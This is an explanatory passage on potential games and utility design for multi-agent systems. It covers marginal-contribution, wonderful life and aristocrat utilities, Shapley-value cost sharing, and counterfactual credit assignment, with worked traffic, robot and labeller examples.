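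In some traffic games, the potential already follows the shared objective. *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets* (Sandholm, 2000) shows that the potential is proportional to the total payoff if all streets are equally sensitive to congestion, meaning that a 1 percent rise in traffic increases the delay by the same percentage on each. Two roads with delays of x and 2x satisfy this condition, but the roads in the toll example do not, because extra traffic does not slow the wide one. The result covers only very large populations, and Sandholm knew of no equivalent for finite ones.

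### From a potential to a good outcome

Alignment is only one part of the case for designing a system as a potential game. The full argument has five premises:

1. W correctly measures what the designer wants.
2. The agents pursue the utilities that the designer assigned to them.
3. They change their actions one at a time.
4. The potential orders the outcomes as W does.
5. The process ends at a joint action where W is high.

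If the utilities are aligned, the fourth premise holds, at least for outcomes connected by a unilateral change. The fifth can still fail, since agents may stop at a poor equilibrium that they could leave only by changing their actions together. The first two premises are about the designer's goals and the agents' motives, and no calculation with the payoffs can establish them.

If W is wrong, aligned agents will reliably pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the narrow road runs past houses, and each car on it harms the residents as much as 2 minutes of delay would. The full cost with zero to four drivers on the narrow road is then 16, 15, 16, 19 and 24, so only one driver should use it. Under the toll of x − 1, two drivers still use it. The potential equals the planner's W exactly, and nothing in the drivers' behaviour would reveal the mistake. A toll of x + 1 would correct it, but the planner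 must first know about the harm to residents. Sandholm acknowledges that the traffic model leaves out pollution and suggests that a planner who values clean air could give more weight to reducing driving time.

A shared objective can also leave out future costs. Wolpert and Tumer consider routers in a communications network that together minimise the cost to all the traffic currently passing through it. This removes the harm that each router's choice does to other current traffic, but it can still give a poor average over time because today's routes affect the cost of traffic that has yet to arrive. Language models trained from human feedback learn from a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what people want. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the gap between the proxy reward and the intended goal among the main difficulties in this training.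 Making the proxy reward a potential would not close that gap.

The agents must also pursue the utilities that the designer has in mind. Suppose the four drivers care only half as much about the toll as the planner assumed. With three on the narrow road, the toll of 2 then counts as only 1, so each bears a cost of 4 and has no reason to leave. Three on the narrow road is an equilibrium again, although the planner calculated that it would not be. Giving people instructions is no easier because, as Sandholm points out, a driver told to take a roundabout route may take a shorter one if the planner cannot observe individual choices.

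Programmed agents usually cannot calculate their assigned utilities exactly, but the design can still work. Wolpert and Tumer gave learning routers utilities intended to align with the network's total cost, though the routers had only imprecise estimates of the costs involved. They almost always avoided Braess' paradox, and they outperformed routers that had exact cost information and sent each packet along its own lowest-cost path.

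### People who label data for an AI system

A potential game can also arise where nobody designed the utilities and the potential serves no public objective. *The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies several influencers who each try to pull a common result x̂ towards their own target. Influencer i chooses a position xᵢ within a bounded range to minimise the squared distance from x̂ to the target tᵢ. The result x̂ is a weighted sum of the positions, possibly plus a fixed background influence.

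Multiplying out this squared distance gives x̂² − 2tᵢx̂ + tᵢ². The first term is the same for everyone. In the second, influencer i controls only the part −2wᵢtᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight on its position. Everything else is outside its control, so an exact potential for the losses is

P = x̂² − 2 Σᵢ wᵢtᵢxᵢ.

The influencers lower P as they reduce their losses. The sum in P rewards each of them for taking a position further in the direction of its own target, and no one else has a reason to want that.

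Wu and colleagues prove that if all the targets differ, at most one influencer avoids an extreme position at equilibrium. An influencer with room to move both ways stays put only if x̂ equals its target, and x̂ cannot equal two different targets. Even an influencer that brings x̂ to its target may have to misrepresent that target. In one example, two influencers choose positions from 0 to 6, and x̂ is the average of the two. One has a target of 2 but must take position 4, because the other is at 0.

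Wu and colleagues simulated AI training with two people who label pairs of possible responses to a single prompt, choosing the one they prefer in each pair. A standard training method then estimates one set of values, here a single number, from all the labels. The two people's true values are −0.1 and 0.3, and each labels 10,000 pairs. Each can take any position from −1 to 1 and label as if it were their true value, and they take turns revising their labels. The trained value was close to the average of the two positions. The table shows the positions and the trained value at each stage, along with the potential and the sum of the two people's losses, both calculated from these figures. The potential is calculated as if the trained value were exactly the average of the positions.

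| Stage | Positions | Trained value | P | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are truthful | −0.1 and 0.3 | 0.103 | −0.09 | 0.080 |
| Person 1 revises | −0.536 and 0.3 | −0.101 | −0.13 | 0.161 |
| Person 2 revises | −0.536 and 1 | 0.209 | −0.30 | 0.104 |
| Person 1 revises | −1 and 1 | 0.024 | −0.40 | 0.092 |

The potential falls at every step, as it must, but the sum of the losses ends up about 14 percent higher than when both people were truthful. Person 1 gains and person 2 loses. The labels no longer reflect what either person believes. If the targets had been −0.1 and 0.1, the exaggerations would have cancelled out and left the trained value almost unchanged, but the labels would have been just as false.

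The experiment is highly simplified. Real labellers rarely see one another's data or get to revise their own after watching a model train, so it is weak evidence of how often people exaggerate in practice. Cai and colleagues group it with other work on people who report their preferences strategically, and treat the problem as designing rules that make honesty worthwhile.

A price like the one on the narrow road would be hard to use here. To align a labeller's loss with the sum of the losses, the planner would have to charge each labeller for the harm done to the other. That harm depends on the other's true values, which the planner collected the labels to find out. In Sandholm's pricing model, a person's private preferences concern only that person's own choice, so the planner can calculate the harm to others without knowing those preferences.

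## Paying each agent for what it adds

The simplest aligned design gives every agent the objective W as its utility. Wolpert and Tumer call such a system a team game, and W is then the team utility. Giving each agent an equal share, W/n, creates the same incentives.

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer compared this design to a company that gives its employees stock options. The options align employees' interests with the company's, since whatever raises the share price also raises their pay. But in a large company, employees can hardly tell how their own work affects the share price, so they have little idea how to raise it.

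### A small effect in a large total

Suppose the two robots do not know what the sites are worth. Robot 1 has the team utility and learns by trying both sites and comparing its average payoffs, while robot 2 chooses at random. Robot 1 receives 10 or 14 at A, an average of 12, and 14 or 4 at B, an average of 9. The averages differ by 3, and robot 2's choices make the payoff at a given site vary with a standard deviation of about 4, so robot 1 can detect the difference within a few dozen tries.

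If we add 49 more pairs of robots, each pair with its own two sites worth 10 and 4, and W is the total for all 50 pairs, Robot 1's choice still makes an average difference of 3. But the other robots' choices now change W too, which raises the standard deviation to about 29. Robot 1 would need about 58 times as many tries to see the difference as clearly as before. Reporting W more accurately would not help, because the noise comes from the other robots' real effects on it.

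### The objective with and without the agent

A better utility leaves out the part of W that has nothing to do with the agent. The marginal-contribution utility is the objective minus what it would be if the agent were absent:

Uᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(∅ᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where ∅ᵢ means that agent i is absent. The subtracted term does not contain agent i's action, so it stays the same when agent i alone changes from aᵢ to a′ᵢ. Therefore

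Uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = W(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

which is the definition of an exact potential with W as the potential. The proof assumes nothing about the form of W, so it works for any objective.

For the two robots, the utilities are:

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | W | Robot 1's utility | Robot 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A | B | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| B | A | 14 | 4 | 10 |
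| B | B | 4 | 0 | 0 |

When both robots are at A, each receives 0, because A would still have a visitor without it. Either can move to B and gain 4, and W also rises by 4. If both start at B, the first to move to A gains 10, and so does W. Once they are apart, a robot that joins the other sees its payoff fall to 0. The only equilibria are therefore the two outcomes in which the robots visit different sites, where W is 14 instead of the 10 they reached under the equal split.

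In this game, a robot's utility is the value of any site that it alone watches. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for objectives that add up the values of the covered items, in which each agent receives the total value of the items that it alone has selected. A robot needs to know only the value of its own site and whether another robot is there. With 50 pairs, the contributions of the other 49 cancel in the subtraction, so robot 1's learning problem is no harder than with one pair.

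The toll on the narrow road worked the same way. A driver's time and toll add up to 2x − 1 minutes. This equals x² − (x − 1)², the road's total delay with that driver minus its total delay without them.

The robots' payoffs add up to W when the robots are apart, but when both are at A, the payoffs add up to 0 even though W is 10. This mismatch doesn't matter for software, but it does when the payoffs must divide a real sum of money. Other rules, such as Shapley shares, exist for that case.

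### Choosing a baseline

Since the subtracted term can be anything that the agent cannot affect, the designer can also compare the agent's action with a fixed baseline action bᵢ instead of its absence:

Uᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Wolpert and Tumer call this the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. They call replacing the agent's action with the baseline "clamping". The baseline need not be an action that the agent could take.

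They also propose comparing the agent's action with the average result of its possible actions, each weighted by a probability:

Uᵢ(a) = W(a) − Σ fᵢ(a′ᵢ) · W(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over agent i's actions a′ᵢ and fᵢ(a′ᵢ) is the probability of each. This is the aristocrat utility. The table shows robot 1's utility with three different baselines, where the aristocrat utility gives A and B equal probabilities.

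| Robot 2 | Robot 1 | W | Baseline: absence | Baseline: site B | Aristocrat utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| A | B | 14 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B | A | 14 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| B | B | 4 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

With every baseline, robot 1's payoff is 4 higher at B than at A when robot 2 is at A, and 10 higher at A than at B when robot 2 is at B. The baselines create the same incentives and equilibria, but their payoff levels differ, which affects how quickly an agent can learn.

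### Alignment and learnability

Besides alignment, Wolpert and Tumer want a utility to have high learnability, meaning that an agent can easily detect the effect of its own action. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* defines learnability as a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the average change in the utility when only the agent's own state changes, and the noise is the average change when only the other agents' states change.

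A later version, from Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, compares two particular actions. In simplified form, it is

learnability = |average payoff from action 1 − average payoff from action 2| ÷ standard deviation due to the others' actions,

where the standard deviation is the square root of the variance averaged over the agent's actions. For robot 1, with all the other robots choosing at random, the ratio is:

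| Utility | Aligned with W | One pair | Fifty pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team utility | Yes | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Wonderful life, baseline of absence | Yes | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Wonderful life, baseline of site B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Aristocrat | Yes | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The numerator of the ratio is 3 in every case, so only the noise differs. With one pair, subtracting a baseline helps little, and a poorly chosen baseline makes learning harder than the team utility does. A marginal contribution helps because it completely removes the noise from the other 49 pairs.

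The aristocrat utility has the highest ratio here, and this is true more generally. Tumer and Wolpert consider all utilities that subtract from W a term the agent cannot affect and find that, under mild approximations, learnability is highest when that term is the average of W over the agent's own possible actions. Whichever action the agent takes, this average tracks the changes in W that the other agents cause, so subtracting it removes as much of that variation as possible.

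A utility can be even easier to learn if it is not aligned with W. If each robot received a site's full value regardless of where the other went, there would be no noise, and one try at each site would be enough. But both would go to A, like the robots that could not see each other. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* illustrates the conflict between alignment and ease of learning with two agents who each choose a number, where W is the product of the two. Raising the first agent's number increases W if the second agent's number is positive and decreases it if that number is negative, so no utility that ignores the second agent can be aligned with W.

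The aristocrat utility is difficult to use in practice because its baseline should use the agent's actual probabilities of choosing each action, and these change as the agent learns. Suppose robot 2 is at A and robot 1 comes to choose B nine times out of ten. The average W rises from 12 to 13.6, so robot 1's utility falls from 2 to 0.4 at B and from −2 to −3.6 at A. The difference between the sites is still 4, but robot 1's earlier payoffs are no longer comparable with new ones. Wolpert and Tumer usually avoid this problem by using a wonderful life utility whose fixed baseline is close to the agent's average action. For an agent with three equally likely actions, this means calculating W as if the agent took one third of each action.

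### Experiments with a crowded bar

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* reports a test of these ideas on a version of the El Farol bar problem. In the original problem, introduced by the economist Brian Arthur, people want to go to a bar only if it is not too crowded. In this version, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights every week. A night with x visitors contributes αx · exp(−x/6) to W, where α is the importance of that night, so the contribution is highest with six visitors. Putting six on every night would take only 42 agents, so for W to be high, most agents have to avoid the nights that contribute most to it.

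The agents were very simple learners. Each kept an estimate of its payoff for every night, adjusted the estimate for the night it had just attended, and usually chose nights with higher estimates, exploring less as time went on. The experimenters compared three payoffs, using the same learning settings for each and averaging over 50 runs:

- an equal share of the night's value,
- the team utility, which is the week's total over all seven nights,
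- the wonderful life utility, which is the night's value minus what it would be with one visitor fewer.

When all seven nights were equally important, the best outcome put six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the remaining night. The crowded night was almost worthless, but the other six stayed uncrowded, for a total W of about 13.2. Under equal sharing, members of the crowd would leave, because each visitor's share is exp(−x/6), which is highest on the emptiest night. The only equilibrium has 24 visitors every night, with a W of only about 3.1. Under the wonderful life utility, an agent in the crowd stays, because it receives almost exactly 0 there and would receive about −0.03 if it joined one of the six good nights.

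The results matched this reasoning. With equal shares, W was poor and got worse as the agents learned. The team utility and the wonderful life utility both led to the best outcome, but the team utility took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the wonderful life utility. When only one night had any value, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. The team utility's performance after 2,000 weeks also fell as the number of agents grew. It required information about all seven nights, while an agent with the wonderful life utility needed to know only the attendance on its own night.

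### Packing bins, choosing formats and combining faulty devices

A bar with seven nights is a convenient test because each night's value depends only on the number of visitors. Wolpert and colleagues tried a harder problem, in which 20 agents each chose a bin for one item, aiming to use as few bins as possible without overfilling any. The agents learned from a smoothed version of this objective, and a search procedure used their choices to propose new arrangements, always keeping those that improved on the current one. After 200 steps, agents with the wonderful life utility used an average of 3.32 bins, compared with 7.84 for the team utility. With the wonderful life utility, 72 percent of runs came within one bin of the best result, while no runs with the team utility did. Simulated annealing, a standard method of random search that uses no learning agents, averaged 6.00 bins, which was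 better than the agents did with the team utility.

The same work shows how much the baseline can matter. In one model, 100 people each chose three of four formats for their home music systems. Their satisfaction depended on their tastes, their friends' choices and each format's popularity. One version of the utility compared a person's choice with using no formats, which amounts to being absent. Another compared it with using all four, which was not a permitted choice. Both versions gave people the same incentives, but the first produced clearly worse results. Wolpert and colleagues note that the first version is essentially the Groves mechanism, a payment scheme from economics that charges people for their effects on others.

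Tumer and Wolpert compared the aristocrat utility with the others on a problem about faulty measuring devices. Each device has a fixed error, and the aim is to choose a subset whose errors average close to zero. One agent per device decided whether to include it. For each system size, they used 20 sets of devices and ran each set 50 times for 200 steps.

With 100 devices, agents with the team utility had difficulty learning, and the aristocrat utility gave the best results. A greedy search, which accepts a new selection only if it is better than the current best, fell between the two. Even random selection improves as the number of devices grows, because more devices offer more ways for errors to cancel. Only the aristocrat utility improved faster than random selection. With 1,000 devices, its average error was as little as one twentieth of the greedy search's. The wonderful life utility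 did not show this advantage, so whether a large group makes use of its size can depend on the choice of baseline.

The researchers who proposed these utilities ran all of these experiments, and they deliberately used crude learners. A more capable learner would learn more from a noisy payoff, so the speed ratios may not hold for other algorithms. The ranking of the utilities is easier to trust because it follows from how much noise each one contains.

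### Actions with later effects

So far, removing an agent has meant removing one action. In a system that runs over time, an agent's action may also change what others do later. Suppose robot 1 blocks a corridor, so robot 2 takes a detour. If the designer deletes robot 1 from the record but keeps the detour, the subtracted term still depends on robot 1's decision to block the corridor. The two-line proof then fails, and the utility may not be aligned.

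Wolpert and Tumer deal with this by clamping the agent's whole effect set, which contains everything its action influences. In the example, that includes robot 2's detour. The designer takes the record of what happened, replaces every affected entry with a fixed value such as zero, and calculates W for the result. The designer does not have to work out what would have happened without robot 1. The altered record may describe something physically impossible, but the subtracted term no longer depends on robot 1's action, so the proof holds again.

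An effect set that is too large preserves alignment but removes less noise. One that is too small can break alignment. Wolpert and Tumer sometimes leave out minor effects, accepting a slight misalignment so that the agents can learn faster.

Their routing experiments, in which learning routers almost always avoided Braess' paradox, used a very rough effect set. For each router and destination, they compared the network's cost with what it would be if all traffic to that destination disappeared, ignoring effects on later traffic. The networks had 5 to 18 routers, and the results are averages over 20 runs. On the network with two highways, at a load of 4, adding a new link raised the average cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4 under shortest-path routing, but only from 72.3 to 73.4 with the learning routers. Across all the networks, the cost was up to 32 percent higher under shortest-path routing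 than with the learning routers.

However, a version of the learners with full knowledge of the traffic made some of their decisions, as a substitute for a better learning algorithm. Without it, the learners did about as well as shortest-path routing on the two-highway network and worse on a larger one. The experiments are evidence that accounting for effects on others works better than ignoring them. But they did not include the team utility, so they provide little evidence about which aligned utility is best for routing.

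### Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a reward it receives after acting. When several agents share one reward, working out how much each one contributed to it is called the credit assignment problem. One answer is the marginal-contribution utility, usually called the difference reward in this field.

Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, designed rewards of this kind for agents whose objective depends on a whole sequence of actions. Colby and Tumer applied the idea to evolutionary algorithms, which improve agents by keeping and varying the fittest. An agent's fitness normally depends heavily on the teammates it happens to have, so Colby and Tumer shaped it using the difference between the team's results with and without that agent, so that selection would favour agents that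 help the whole system.

A difference reward requires the value of W for a joint action that never took place. Finding that value is easy when the designer has a formula for W, as in the bar problem. With a complicated simulation, it may require a new run for every agent, and in the physical world it may be impossible.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues at Oxford addressed this with counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA. During training, a neural network called the critic learns to estimate Q(s, a), the team's expected future reward when the agents take joint action a in state s. COMA then judges agent i's action by

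Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) · Q(s, (a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)),

where πᵢ(a′ᵢ) is the probability that agent i would choose a′ᵢ given what it has observed. This is the aristocrat utility with the critic's estimate in place of W. The critic can estimate the value of all the actions that agent i might have taken, so there is no need to run the simulation again. Foerster and colleagues tested the method on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit.

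COMA also avoids the difficulty with changing probabilities. It raises the probability of actions that score above the agent's current average and lowers the probability of those below it, instead of comparing new payoffs with stored old ones. Subtracting the average makes each learning step less noisy without changing the expected direction, because the average is the same whichever action the agent takes. The weak point is the critic, which must estimate the value of actions that the agents may rarely have tried. If those estimates are wrong, the agents receive credit for contributions they would not have made.

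Piliouras and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in 2026 that the wonderful life utility, which they treat as the same thing as game theory's marginal-contribution utility, is widely used for credit assignment in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

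## Dividing the whole value among agents, and the limits on design

Marginal-contribution utilities need not add up to the objective W. This matters when the utilities are shares of real revenue or of a real bill rather than numbers in an agent's software. Suppose two households use the same cable, which costs 12 whether one or both use it. Neither household adds to the cost once the other is connected, so under marginal contributions neither pays, and the cable's owner must cover all 12.

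A distribution rule divides a resource's value among the agents using that resource. The rule is budget-balanced if, for every possible group of users, the shares add up to exactly the value that the group produces. The equal split is budget-balanced, but agents can end up repeating the same cycle of choices forever. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is also budget-balanced, and games that use it always have a pure equilibrium.

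### Averaging over orders of arrival

Suppose a resource is worth 10 when only agent 1 uses it, 6 when only agent 2 does, and 12 when both do. If the agents arrive one at a time and each receives the value it adds, an agent's Shapley share is the average of what it receives over all possible orders of arrival.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 arrives first | 10 | 2 | 12 |
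| Agent 2 arrives first | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley share | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Marginal contribution | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The amounts add up to 12 in each order, so the agents' average amounts do too. The marginal contribution is calculated as if every agent were the last to arrive, which leaves 4 of the 12 undistributed.

For a group S of any size, agent i's Shapley share is

f(i, S) = Σ [ |T|! (|S| − |T| − 1)! / |S|! ] · [W(T ∪ {i}) − W(T)],

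where the sum runs over every group T that could have arrived before i, and the factorials give the probability that exactly this group did. With 20 agents at a resource, there are 524,288 such groups for each agent. A marginal contribution requires only two values of W. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, note that some applications have enough structure to allow shortcuts.

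The simplest shortcut applies when a resource's value depends only on the number of users. The k-th arrival then adds the same amount whoever it is, and each agent is equally likely to arrive in any position, so all agents add the same amount on average and get equal shares. The two robots' equal split of a site was therefore a Shapley split. Shapley shares guarantee an equilibrium, but the robots' poor result shows that it may not be the best outcome.

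### The potential behind the Shapley value

The four-step test shows why these shares produce a potential. Suppose each agent either uses the resource or stays away and gets nothing, and let x₁ and x₂ be their shares when both use it. If agent 1 joins first, agent 1 gains 10 and agent 2 then gains x₂. If agent 2 joins first, agent 2 gains 6 and agent 1 then gains x₁. An exact potential exists only if both orders give the same total, so 10 + x₂ = 6 + x₁. Budget balance also requires x₁ + x₂ = 12. The only solution is x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 4, which are the Shapley shares.

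Monderer and Shapley proved this for any number of agents. If agents choose whether to take part, and those who stay out get nothing, the Shapley value is the only budget-balanced rule that always gives the game an exact potential. To see why, let P(S) be the potential when the group S takes part, with P = 0 when nobody does. An agent's share must then be P(S) minus the value of P without that agent, and these differences must add up to W(S) for every group. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, prove that only one function P meets this requirement and that the differences are the Shapley shares. It can be built up from smaller groups to larger ones:

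P(S) = [W(S) + Σ P(S without i)] / |S|,

where the sum runs over the members i of S. In the example, P is 10 for agent 1 alone, 6 for agent 2 alone, and (12 + 6 + 10)/2 = 14 for both. The shares are 14 − 6 = 8 and 14 − 10 = 4. A Shapley share is therefore a marginal contribution to P instead of W.

With several resources, the potential of the whole game is the sum of the resources' P functions. An agent that joins a resource gains the amount by which P rises there, and loses the amount by which P falls when it leaves. When only the number of users matters, this sum is Rosenthal's formula.

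Shapley shares also stop the endless cycle in Marden and Wierman's example of equal sharing. The example has two resources, X and Y. X is worth 6 to player 1 alone, 4 to player 2 alone and 6 to both together, while the corresponding values for Y are 5, 1 and 10. When the players are together, their Shapley shares are 4 and 2 at X, and 7 and 3 at Y. The only equilibrium has player 1 at Y and player 2 at X, for a W of 9. The best outcome has both at Y, for a W of 10, but it is not an equilibrium because player 2 gets 3 there and could get 4 at X. Marginal contributions would keep both players at Y, but would give them 9 and 5, a total of 4 more than the value Y produces.

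A converse also holds for games that have nothing to do with sharing. According to *A Shapley value representation of potential games* (2001), a game has an exact potential if and only if each player's payoff is its Shapley share in some cooperative game, with one such game for each joint action. The value of a group in these cooperative games must depend only on its own members' actions, since otherwise the condition would not restrict the payoffs.

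### Why no other kind of rule is safe

Other rules can be compared by splitting W into parts, each belonging to a particular group of agents. In the first example, agent 1 adds 10 and agent 2 adds 6, but their contributions overlap, so having both adds a further −4. The Shapley value divides this −4 equally between them. Marginal contributions subtract the full 4 from each agent's share, so 4 goes undistributed.

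A weighted Shapley value divides each group's part among its members in proportion to fixed positive weights. With weights of 3 and 1, agent 1 bears 3 of the overlap and agent 2 bears 1, so the shares are 7 and 5. A generalised weighted Shapley value adds priority classes and gives each group's part only to its members in the highest class present. If agent 2 alone is in the highest class, it bears the whole overlap and the shares are 10 and 2.

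Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman ask which rules guarantee a pure equilibrium. In their model, each agent chooses a set of resources, and each resource has a local welfare function that gives its value for every possible group of users. An agent's share depends only on who is using the resource, and resources with the same welfare function use the same rule. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for any fixed set of local welfare functions, the distribution rules guarantee a pure equilibrium in all games if and only if they are equivalent to generalised weighted Shapley values on some ground welfare functions. The weights and priority classes must be the same at every resource. The ground welfare function is the total that the rule actually pays out,

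W′(S) = Σ f(i, S), summed over the members i of S,

so it equals W exactly when the rule is budget-balanced.

Equal sharing at X and Y fails because, although the split at each resource is a generalised weighted Shapley value, no single set of weights and classes produces both. At X, the joint part is 6 − 6 − 4 = −4. Player 1 receives 3 instead of 6 and player 2 receives 3 instead of 4, so player 1 bears three quarters of the overlap. At Y, the joint part is 10 − 5 − 1 = 4, and equal shares of 5 give all of it to player 2.

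Earlier results had reached a similar conclusion only for budget-balanced rules, and only by constructing one particularly difficult welfare function. The theorem rules out the extra freedom a designer might have expected from knowing the actual welfare functions or not needing to balance a budget. Generalised weighted Shapley values always produce weighted potential games or a slight variation on them, so any rule that guarantees an equilibrium in all games must produce potential games too. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call this surprising because potential games are a small part of the games that have a pure equilibrium.

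W affects the agents only through what the rule gives them, so the proof begins by treating any rule as a budget-balanced division of its own W′. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues then derive a series of conditions and, for any rule that violates one, construct a game without an equilibrium. For example, an agent who adds nothing to any group must receive nothing, and its presence must not change the others' shares. Another condition requires two agents to divide the parts they have in common in the same proportion in every group.

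The phrase "all games" covers every possible set of resources and every possible set of options for the agents. A designer who faces one known game may be able to do without a potential. Suppose Y is worth 14 to both players instead of 10. Under equal sharing, both players choosing Y is an equilibrium, because each receives 7 and neither wants to leave for X. Yet around the four-step cycle, player 1's gains sum to 1 and player 2's to 5. Both sums are positive, so no positive weights can make them cancel, and the game has neither an exact nor a weighted potential. Restricting the agents' options can also help. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a rule for coverage problems that guarantees an equilibrium without being a generalised weighted Shapley value, as long as each agent can choose only one resource. They leave open which restrictions are enough in general.

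In the theorem's second form, the safe rules are generalised weighted marginal contributions to a different ground function, which is P for ordinary Shapley shares. Once P is known for every group, an agent needs only two of its values to find its share, but calculating P requires exponentially many values of W. *Characterizing Distribution Rules for Cost Sharing Games* (Gopalakrishnan, 2013) presents this as a trade-off between balancing the budget and keeping the computation manageable.

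Marden and Wierman (2013), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, prove that budget-balanced utilities that are also local and scalable cannot guarantee that the best allocation is an equilibrium. For example, when both robots are at site A, they must divide its value of 10, so at least one of them gets 5 or more. Suppose the other robot can reach only A. In the best outcome, the robot that gets at least 5 at A goes to B instead, but it gets only 4 there, so it moves back to A. Changing the weights only changes which robot has this incentive to move.

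### Adding shared estimates to the game

Local information can restrict a design even when there is no budget to balance. An agent's marginal-contribution utility depends on the actions of all agents that affect its contribution to W. If W links distant agents, an agent may need to know actions that it cannot observe.

Li and Marden (2011), in *Decoupling Coupled Constraints Through Utility Design*, show that this can make the task impossible. In their example, agents start with different numbers and must all settle on the average. Each agent's cost may depend only on its own and its neighbours' current and starting numbers, and the same formula must work for any network. Suppose four agents in a line start with 10, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 2.5. Adding a fifth agent with 0 at the end lowers the average to 2. Each agent in the longer line has the same starting number, and neighbours with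 the same starting numbers, as some agent in the shorter line. So if no agent in the shorter line can lower its cost by moving when all are at 2.5, none in the longer line can either, and the wrong answer, 2.5, is an equilibrium there too.

In *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, Li and Marden get round such limits by adding state variables to the game, which carry over from one step to the next. These variables are each agent's estimates of every agent's value, including its own. At each step, an agent can change its own value and pass part of its estimates to its neighbours.

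With three agents, the estimates of agent 1's value must always add up to three times that value, so once all the estimates agree, they are correct. If the value is 2, agent 1 might start with an estimate of 6 and the others with 0. Agent 1 then passes some of its estimate to a neighbour, who can pass some of it further, until all three hold 2. If agent 1 raises its value by 1, it adds 3 to its own estimate to keep the total correct, and the exchange continues.

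Each agent's cost has two components. One applies the designer's objective to the agent's own estimates and its neighbours', and the other penalises differences between those estimates. The agent can calculate both from local information. Li and Marden prove that the result is a state-based potential game, in which a single potential tracks each agent's cost in every state. At every equilibrium where the state no longer changes, all the estimates are correct and the agents' values minimise the objective, provided that the objective is a smooth convex cost, the network is connected, and at least one of several mild conditions holds, such as having an odd number of agents.

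Li and Marden tested the design in a simulation with 10 agents who divided their traffic among five routes. Each agent could observe at most two others. The agents did worse at first than a central algorithm with full information, but took about as long to reach the solution. Making the method more local requires more memory and messages, since each of the n agents stores n estimates. The method also depends on agents passing on their estimates as programmed, which a designer can expect of software but not of competitors.

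### When one agent loses sight of another

A system can also lose information after the designer has finished. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, consider a potential game in which W is the potential and its highest value is 1. Player 1 can no longer observe player 2's action, so for each of its own actions it knows only which payoffs are possible. It replaces them with a single proxy payoff, such as the highest, lowest or average.

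The failure seems harmless if player 2 hardly affects player 1. Suppose player 1 chooses between Stay and Go, and player 2's choice of x or y can change player 1's payoff by at most 0.01:

| Player 1's action | Player 2 plays x | Player 2 plays y |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Go | 0.015 | 0.025 |

The highest, lowest and average payoffs are all better for Go, so player 1 chooses Go under any of these proxies. If player 2 is playing x, choosing Go lowers player 1's true payoff by 0.005, and W falls by the same amount. The other players then respond, and player 1 may face another choice of the same kind. The other players' moves raise W, but perhaps by less than player 1's mistakes lower it. Over a long series of such choices, W can fall from 1 to almost 0.

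Brown and colleagues prove that this can happen however small player 2's effect is, provided it is nonzero. For every ε above zero, there is a potential game in which player 2 can change player 1's payoff by no more than ε, yet W at the best outcome the agents can settle on after the failure is at most ε times W at the worst outcome they could settle on before it. The result covers every proxy that rises when all the possible payoffs rise, even if player 1 picks the proxy after seeing the game. Noisy learning, in which agents occasionally choose inferior actions, normally favours the highest potential, but it does not prevent this loss.

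With a proxy of this kind, one mistaken move can lower W by at most 2ε. When ε is small, W can therefore fall far only through a long series of mistakes, which requires a game with many joint actions. Brown and colleagues show that under noisy learning, W stays at or above 1 − 8εm, where m is the number of joint actions, provided that the proxy lies between the lowest and highest possible payoffs. With ε at 0.001 and three agents who have two actions each, m is 8 and W is at least 0.936. With seven such agents, m is 128 and the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

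When every agent has the team utility W and player 1 assumes the highest possible payoff, the best outcome remains an equilibrium and no new equilibria appear. Player 1 is assuming that player 2 will do what is best for player 1, which player 2 tries to do because they have the same utility. A marginal-contribution utility lacks this advantage, because the subtraction that makes it easy to learn also removes information about how good the whole outcome is.

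Even with the team utility, noisy learning can lead to a very poor outcome when only player 1 can no longer observe player 2. The outcome improves if none of the other players can observe player 2 either. If they all assume the highest possible payoff, noisy learning leads to a W of at least 1 − ε. Brown and colleagues suggest that deliberately cutting off more communication might sometimes help, but caution against using this as design advice without further study.

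### Private costs and a fixed budget

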